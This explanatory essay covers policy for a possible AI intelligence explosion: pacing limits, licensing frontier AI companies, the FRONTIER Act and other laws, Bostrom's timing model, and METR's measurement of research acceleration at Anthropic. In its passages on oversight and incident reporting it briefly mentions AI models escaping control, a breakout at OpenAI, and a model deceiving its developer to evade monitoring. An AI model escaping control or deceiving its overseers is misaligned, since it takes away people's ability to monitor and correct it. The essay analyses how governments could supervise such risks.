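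Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September at "a real competitive cost". If so, companies will sometimes pause on their own, at least for a while, though that is still far from committing to stop at a level agreed in advance.

### Acting before it is too late

A good limit needs a measure that tracks danger and gives enough warning to act, and existing measures tend to do only one of these well. Developers can measure loss early, before they give a model tools or put it to work, but it indicates little about whether the model will misbehave. An incident such as the Hugging Face attack is much better evidence of danger, but it comes only after the dangerous model exists.

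Direct measures of research ability would be a useful compromise, but they are becoming less reliable just as they become more important, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026). Their results can also change very quickly. Anthropic reported in August that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If a government had chosen to begin drafting rules at 10%, the company would have passed that level long before the rules came into force.

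Governments could respond by setting thresholds well below the level they fear and agreeing in advance on what happens when one is crossed. This would produce more false alarms, but they would be less damaging under IFP's approach, because a company restricted by mistake would lose some research speed but could still sell its existing models. A full stop would do far more damage, so officials would be tempted to wait for stronger evidence.

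### Rivals outside the agreement

The leading American companies are closer to agreement than they were in 2023, when none of them paused. Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's September essay within hours. But supporting a slowdown in principle is easier than accepting a specific limit, especially one that would bind some companies sooner than others. If a common limit were set on how advanced AI systems could be, the leader would have to stop first and its competitors could catch up. A common limit on the speed of progress would keep the companies in the same order, so those behind would have less reason to sign.

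Chinese developers present a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. If American companies halved their speed while that company kept its current pace, it would catch up after a year, and the slowdown would have delayed the frontier by only six months. This is well short of the extra year or two Amodei wants.

Amodei and IFP would therefore keep or tighten export controls on chips to lengthen the American lead, while also seeking agreement with China. The two aims may conflict. China would have less reason to accept a limit that kept it in second place, and might join only in exchange for the chips that the controls deny it. A limit lasting more than a few months would probably need China's participation and a way for each side to check that the other was complying.

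## The case for licensing and supervising AI companies

A limit on AI progress works only if somebody can see what companies are doing and has the legal power to stop them. Supporters of licensing and supervision want to give a national authority that access and that power. Some want the authority to enforce agreed limits on the speed of AI progress. Others want companies licensed and supervised however fast AI advances, for the same reason that governments certify aircraft and approve medicines.

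In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. He proposes rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, under which frontier models would go through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse a release that fell short of high safety standards. He had earlier favoured disclosure laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos has since shown that binding rules are needed.

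The comparison with aircraft is weaker for a fast transition, because a frontier model could do its most consequential work, building its successor, before the company releases it. An aircraft in its hangar endangers nobody, so a regulator can wait until the maker wants to fly it.

### How a licence would work

The main bill before the US Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license the evaluators who assess AI companies but not the companies themselves. It is still a good guide to how licensing the companies might work, because its drafters had to answer most of the same questions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

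A licensing law first has to define who must apply. The FRONTIER Act covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a company could not avoid the law by moving compute from the first stage of training to later ones. Heavier duties depend on how much a company has spent and taken in. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $10 billion and $5 billion.

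Compute and spending are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A trigger based on capability would be more closely related, but somebody would have to design the tests and keep them up to date. For an intelligence explosion, the most relevant trigger would be how much of a company's research is automated. For example, a company might need permission to continue once AI did half of its research with only high-level supervision. But the company would be measuring its own automation, and the result would depend on how it divided research into tasks. A sensible law could use spending to decide which companies to watch and automation to decide when they need permission.

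The applicant then has to show that its model is safe enough, which under the FRONTIER Act means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through weapons, crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits unsupervised, or the model's escape from control. This standard could permit a lot of danger. If a company expected its model to produce $1 trillion in benefits, a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster would pass, since the expected loss is only $100 billion. A fixed limit on risk, which no promised benefit could offset, would be stricter.

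Private evaluators would apply the standard, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee them. Each very large developer would have to hire an evaluator, which would report to the company and the government at least every six months and recommend corrections, but could not forbid anything. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is closer to a licence, though only for release. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before companies could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

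Under a true licence, a company that is refused permission has to stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could carry on until the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, and the procedure would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. If the risk is too urgent, the Secretary can skip advance notice.
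2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on fresh findings.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington and then appeal. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

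If the company requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue the final order. A Secretary who missed that deadline could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

The penalties vary greatly by violation. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring ten years in prison. Operating without registering would cost a large developer $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of what even the smallest such company spends on AI development.

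An order would also cover later models trained substantially on the stopped model's outputs. This matters for self-improvement, because a company could otherwise use those outputs to train a replacement. But the order may not cover a successor trained on other data, even if the stopped model wrote the successor's training program.

### Development before release

AI companies often use new models in their own AI research before releasing them to the public, according to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that hosted Toner and colleagues' workshop. An intelligence explosion could therefore run through several generations of models before any was released. If a company built a new generation every three months, each with software four times as efficient as the last, and released only the fourth, a regulator that examined models only at release would see one model, with software 256 times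 as efficient as that of the last model it had examined. The company would already have used the three models in between for AI research.

Strict release rules could even make this worse. If release required months of testing and internal use required none, a company would have more reason to keep its best models to itself.

A licence could apply earlier, before a training run or before a company uses a new model for research. The second option targets the feedback loop more directly, because regulators could examine the finished model before it helped build the next one. The company would have to run the model to test it, so the law would need to allow limited use in an isolated environment. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring automated research to take place on secure networks with no outside connection. They also want governments to monitor high-stakes experiments and be able to shut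 them down.

The FRONTIER Act would do part of this. Its evaluators would assess a model's internal use as well as its release, and an emergency order could stop internal use, release or development. But a sharp rise in research automation would not trigger any duty. To issue an order, the Secretary would have to find an imminent risk of deaths or damage, which could be very hard to prove for a model used mainly to build better models.

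### How long a review can take

A regulator's deadlines mean less as progress accelerates. If progress is twice as fast as before, a 90-day review spans about six months of progress at the old rate. If it is ten times as fast, the same review spans two and a half years. The table applies this to time limits in the FRONTIER Act:

| Step | Time allowed | Old-rate progress at 2× speed | Old-rate progress at 10× speed |
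|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports a critical safety incident | 3 days | 6 days | 1 month |
| Provisional order expires | 45 days | 3 months | 15 months |
| Final order expires | 90 days | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Longest gap between evaluators' reports | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| Law passes to deadline for hiring an evaluator | 18 months | 3 years | 15 years |

The last row assumes that officials write the licensing rules in the 180 days allowed and license the first evaluator the day they finish. Companies would then have a year to hire an evaluator. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches ten times today's speed about 17 months after AI systems take over all the research. If Congress passed the bill on the day AI systems took over, companies might not have evaluators until after progress had reached that speed.

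What a company may do during a review matters as much as how long the review takes. If the company needs permission to use a model internally, a slow review delays the research that depends on that model. If it needs permission only for release, development continues, and by the time the regulator approves the model, the company may already have much more capable ones. A stop order works more like the first case, since the model stays off during the legal dispute.

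However, if every model had to wait for a 90-day review, four reviews would take up almost the whole year, and most would probably find nothing alarming. Continuous supervision could shorten the reviews, because an examiner who already works inside the company would not have to start from the beginning each time.

### What supervisors would need to see

Chan and colleagues want frontier companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, how they allocate research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. These figures are much more informative together. If AI's share of research rose from 26% to 80% and progress did not speed up, bottlenecks would probably be offsetting the gain. If both rose while spending on chips stayed flat, that would be good evidence of a software feedback loop. Spending data, including compute use, would also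 show whether a company was moving chips from customers to its own research agents. Reports on AI's role in decisions, such as which training run to start next, would indicate whether people could still interrupt the process.

CSET found that the first disclosure laws do not focus on indicators of research automation, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish about it.

Regular reports are the cheapest way to collect the figures, but companies write them and they arrive late. California already requires companies to submit a summary every three months of the risks from using their own models internally, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. If AI progress became ten times faster, each summary would cover what used to be two and a half years of progress. Auditors embedded in the companies could notice a change within days and check whether the reports were true.

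A company can only report an incident it has noticed. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting limit starts when a developer has reason to believe there has been an incident, such as a loss of control or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. According to Senator Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its July breakout, so even with this rule the government would have heard about it late. Outside testers have since found gaps in one company's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

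Employees may know about problems that a company has missed or prefers not to report. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no section on whistleblower protections, though its June forerunner, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, did. IFP wants Congress to pass such protections. Adding them would be an easy way to improve the bill. A handful of researchers may be the first to see AI progress accelerate, and they may risk their jobs by reporting it.

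### Laws in force and on the table

None of the main measures is a full licensing system:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main means of supervision | How officials could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Risk assessments and reports to the European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No direct power; fines |
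| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | No direct power; fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House | Licensed evaluators and annual audits | Order from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Evaluators who certify themselves | Petition to a federal court |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors, board reviews | None |

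The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it. The Act's main weakness here is that it largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

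SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations and put most duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already do. Such a law mainly stops companies from abandoning those practices under pressure, and does not help a government that wants them to do more.

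The FRONTIER Act would override much of this. One clause would bar states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reports, and a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as its targets. The clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, so California's protections might survive. In exchange, the companies that spend the most would face much stronger supervision than any state now imposes. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

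Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, also relies on outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The thresholds for harm are much the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The biggest difference is that a federal court would decide whether to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade the court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators.

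In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim points out that the draft bill would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the company, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. As a result, only Congress could strengthen the rules, although Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year.

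Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. A combined bill could take those provisions and keep the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators and emergency orders. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino also said the draft leaves out some things Anthropic wants, partly because ideas such as pacing are too new for the company to have put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

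*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House prefers agreements with companies to regulation. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. The administration is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for board reviews and control standards. Because the minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, the auditors may have no common standard to check against for the first month. The accord could put auditors inside companies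 more than a year before the FRONTIER Act would, but nothing obliges a company to keep an auditor it dislikes.

### Companies that shape their own rules

The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties apply only to companies that have spent $10 billion in three years. The common objection that large companies will use regulation to shut out smaller competitors therefore has little force against it.

Companies' influence over their evaluators is a bigger problem. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects that under Anthropic's draft, self-certified auditors would compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act would reduce this pressure by licensing evaluators, setting rules on conflicts of interest and having Congress's audit office report each year on evaluators' independence. But a company would still choose and pay its own evaluator,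 and the bill would protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would give them one less reason to be careful. A government could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry.

### Officials who use the power badly

Officials can also use the power to refuse a license for political ends. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked an earlier draft bill from the Center for AI Policy as an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (government censorship before publication). Mowshowitz dismisses this criticism as a reflex in *RTFB*, but the worry about arbitrary power is still reasonable.

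The US government can already disrupt AI companies without a licensing law. In 2026 an export control directive from the Trump administration led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. Officials would have to give reasons, meet deadlines and defend a final order in court. A clear law could therefore protect companies better than the present arrangement, though officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as trade.

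### Too few people and too few tests

Frontier companies can pay far more than governments for the same few experts. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. A company just large enough to need an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, about 40 times that amount.

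The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, objects that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. More money won't produce those methods immediately. This is a strong argument against requiring proof of safety straight away, because officials would have to refuse everyone or approve models on weak evidence. It is a weaker argument against supervision, because even without a reliable test for dangerous behaviour, an examiner can check who has access to a model, whether its monitoring works and whether the company follows its own rules.

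### Leaks of secrets

Each additional person with access to a frontier AI company's secrets is another possible route for theft. Those secrets would be worth most during an intelligence explosion, when a rival could gain years of progress at once by stealing a model. But auditors rarely need to take anything with them. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could require the annual auditors to work on the premises and could restrict their notes. The Act would also exempt evaluators' reports from public records requests.

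The same protections can hide bad news, because companies could redact published reports to protect trade secrets. At least one outside assessment of a frontier company has already appeared with evidence missing. The best compromise is probably to give the government full access and the public an edited version, but the public would then have to trust the officials who read the full version.

### Thresholds that age

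Like the compute limits in the proposed bans, the FRONTIER Act's threshold would become less effective as algorithms improve, because dangerous models need less compute each year. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but never lower it. Raising it would spare small companies from new duties as computing gets cheaper, but catching dangerous models that use less compute would require lowering it.

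The leading companies will probably stay above the threshold because they keep using more compute. But a company behind them could use more efficient methods to match today's most capable models without training a "frontier model" in the legal sense, and the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order against it. Congress could close this gap by letting officials lower the threshold, or by also covering any model that matches the abilities of models already above it.

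## The case for preparing without slowing development

Licensing requirements and limits on the speed of AI development restrict companies before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Supporters of preparation would not slow development for now, but would have governments hire experts, collect information and strengthen defences. Some expect to need strict rules later and want governments to be able to write them well. Others think slowing AI would be a mistake at any point, because people would die waiting for its benefits.

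### Capacity first, rules later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue for building capacity from four assumptions:

- Within ten years, AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or which rules would work best.
- Governments will have to oversee it to some extent, because it will have military uses.
- Building institutions that can do this takes years.

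If the second assumption is right, detailed rules written today will probably be wrong, and if the fourth is right, a government that waits for certainty will be unprepared. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later.

Laws about technology can become outdated quickly. The US Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its best reasoning system. An agency could have changed the threshold quickly, but the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill.

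Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget. They want governments to spend almost without limit on confidential reporting by companies, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, and a reserve corps of outside experts for emergencies. They argue that, given the stakes, even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. The burden on companies would be small. For example, a reporting rule that the US government proposed and then abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

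This is a good argument for measures that cost only money. But almost any measure passes a 5% test, so the test is little help in choosing between measures that need the same few experts.

### Measures that pay off either way

The Institute for Progress is less sure that governments should ever slow AI down. In a shorter version of its August report, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They therefore looked for measures worth taking even if no explosion comes. Each had to meet five criteria:

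1. It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
4. It does not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The 23 measures fall into seven groups:

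| Group | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed |
| Government expertise | 3 | Federal AI testers work inside frontier companies |
| Risk management | 1 | Officials and companies plan for the "day after" explosive growth |
| Verification | 6 | Prizes for ways to check how a rival uses its chips |
| Resilience | 2 | AI finds and fixes flaws in widely used software |
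| A longer US lead | 7 | Tighter export controls on chipmaking machines |
| Diplomacy | 2 | The US and China develop shared guidelines on automated research |

Some of these measures fit the criteria better than others. A network that detects new diseases early would be useful whatever happens to AI. But two of the measures for lengthening the US lead would make it easier to build power plants and data centres. IFP reports that the leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers, so much of the new capacity could speed up the research that the other measures are meant to prepare for. IFP expects that a longer lead would let companies move chips from automated research to safety work and customers, but nothing in the plan would make them do so.

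### Defences and resilience

IFP defines AI resilience as the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. One reason to build it is that restrictions on American models give only temporary protection, because Chinese and open-weight models have historically been about eight months behind the frontier. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare. IFP also estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, defenders with a frontier model would have about three times the ability of attackers eight months behind, but they would have to use that advantage again with each new generation of models.

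IFP proposes a three-year national effort to give defenders of critical infrastructure free compute and AI tools for finding security flaws. Another project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of errors. It would secure the most important software before 2030. That could be too late if Clark is right that AI research will probably run without people by the end of 2028.

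Biological defence is harder, because AI can give attackers know-how but can't supply the factories that defenders need. IFP wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. It also wants the government to spend $80 million a year on looking for new pathogens in wastewater, travellers and hospitals, to stockpile respirators, and to keep vaccine plants ready. As of mid-2025, AI had no significant measured effect on novices' ability to make biological weapons, though models have since improved. Most of these defences would be worth having even if AI never helps a terrorist, because they would also work against natural pandemics.

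In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and treat resilience as the main alternative to restricting AI. They argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message, for example, but a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about what the user will do with it. They also oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many people would then depend on the same few models, and one flaw could harm them all. Their policy relies on slow adoption to give defenders time, and it does little about a model that escapes from the company building it.

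### A longer lead as a way to buy time

Export controls are the main tool in IFP's plan for buying time. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, which gives it a lead of about eight months. Its advantage in producing compute is much larger, between 50-fold and 100-fold. China has more compute than this production gap would suggest because its companies can still get advanced chips through approved sales, smuggling, foundries that may be supplying front companies, and cloud services. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's best chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

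Tighter controls could raise the compute advantage well above 100-fold, but IFP expects this to add only several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add another seven months, according to an estimate from the US industry, which would benefit from the restrictions. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. The lead these estimates start from may also have changed. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available American ones.

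A thief could erase any lead by stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters). IFP says that well-resourced state hackers can already do this. It wants the government to set security standards and build a highly secure data centre to test them. The research organisation RAND estimates that a small version would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million, much less than the billions that frontier companies spend each year. This security work would also be useful under a pause, since a company that stopped development would still have a dangerous model to protect.

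### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best recent argument that speed itself is good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky heart surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them.

Bostrom first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

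(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These are break-even points for average life expectancy, and a risk below them may still be unacceptable.

The choice is usually about when to build superintelligence, so Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. As a rough rule, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying that year anyway. With a constant death rate, a life expectancy of 40 years means 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a fifth of what is left. The risk falls by 4 percentage points in the first year but only by about 2 in the fourth, so the best delay is three years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the initial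 risk is very high and safety research is slow. Waiting is mostly pointless if research barely reduces the risk.

But the 2.5% figure is too high for the next few years, because most people alive today are not close to death. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Using that rate, the best delay in the example rises from three years to eight. Bostrom's argument still counts against a halt lasting decades, but it is compatible with a much longer slowdown than any company has proposed.

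*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only people alive today. In an online posting of the paper, Bostrom stresses that it leaves out other important factors and that he set aside an analysis aimed at reducing the risk of extinction. Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, but he still wants to slow down.

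Some opponents of a pause fear that AI development would never recover from one. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that rapid progress depends on investment, and that investors who left during a pause would be hard to win back. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long halt unlikely because people would hardly forget such a valuable technology. AI funding has collapsed and recovered before, which supports Grace's view, but the recoveries took years.

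### Bad rules and central control

Libertarians such as Adam Thierer, whom Winter and Bullock discuss, think governments should mostly enforce existing laws and let companies innovate without permission. Their best example is nuclear power, which heavy regulation made expensive. Winter and Bullock accept that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. But they point out that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market. Opposing all new rules therefore makes most sense to people who doubt that AI will become that powerful.

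In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, John Thornhill warns that fast AI development could also produce the bad rules its supporters fear, if a disaster led regulators to overreact.

Another worry is that any authority able to control AI development would itself become dangerous. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could use them to entrench themselves or punish opponents. They cite the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic in a contract dispute as an example. Supporters of pacing see a similar danger in doing nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, doubts that a free society would survive if one company pulled far ahead with AI that outperformed people at everything and no government could restrain it. Controls that a court or legislature can review would reduce the risk of government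 abuse, but they take time to use.

### Who would act on the warning

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that safe development depends on safety research and the ability to judge risk and to hold AI development back when necessary. Preparation would help a lot with the first two but much less with the third. Under IFP's plan, crossing a danger threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources away from risky research. Without new emergency powers, the US government might see an intelligence explosion coming and still need a new law from Congress, which passed only 27 in 2023 by Winter and Bullock's count.

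Winter and Bullock suggest that legislatures pass conditional rules in advance, which would take effect only if a specified event occurred. This would solve much of the problem, because the decision would come before the emergency. But someone would have to choose the trigger now, despite the uncertainty that made Winter and Bullock want to wait. They also reply that a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support building capacity in the meantime. Mowshowitz adds that unprepared governments would act too late or, more likely, clumsily, with whatever tools they had.

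A longer lead has the same weakness, since it gives more time for safety only if the leader slows down while ahead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that companies need a lead before they can take expensive safety measures, and that if the leaders paused now, their rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The writer Scott Alexander has defended a similar plan, in which the most careful companies would get as far ahead as possible, agree among themselves to pause just before AI became dangerous, and then work on safety until their rivals had almost caught up.

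The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that every side in a race believes it is the good one, so in practice this plan is the same as just trying to win. The lead may also be very short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Export controls can't fix that, because they hold back Chinese companies and not Anthropic's American competitors.

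The careful companies would therefore have to stop together. In a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that a promise to pause later is easier to get than a pause now, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence, as a later pause would require. He would have one company stop first and resume if no others followed.

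Even a well-used lead provides at most its own length in extra time. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, IFP's best case of just over two years would be enough to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

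## What measurements inside AI companies show about acceleration

Governments need these policies more urgently if AI has already begun to speed up AI research. Until late 2026, almost all the evidence on this came from the AI companies. The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

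### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not try them itself. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the date when most employees got access to a model was especially useful, because employees can use a model long before its public release.

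Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a computer or another model can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In METR's main analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

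That interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the combined figure is a worse guide to Anthropic's real progress. Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, so future changes in speed will be harder to measure.

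METR also used evidence beyond the index, but readers can't see most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who worries about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

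There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The result was also higher than some well-informed outsiders had predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

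### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If progress is now twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

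The 80% figure is a guess, and Anthropic staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more ideas with AI. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR also found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding matters more for the dispute over bottlenecks than the doubling does, because sceptics expect a shortage of chips or ideas to hold progress back. It is also among the hardest findings to check, because Anthropic redacted the details.

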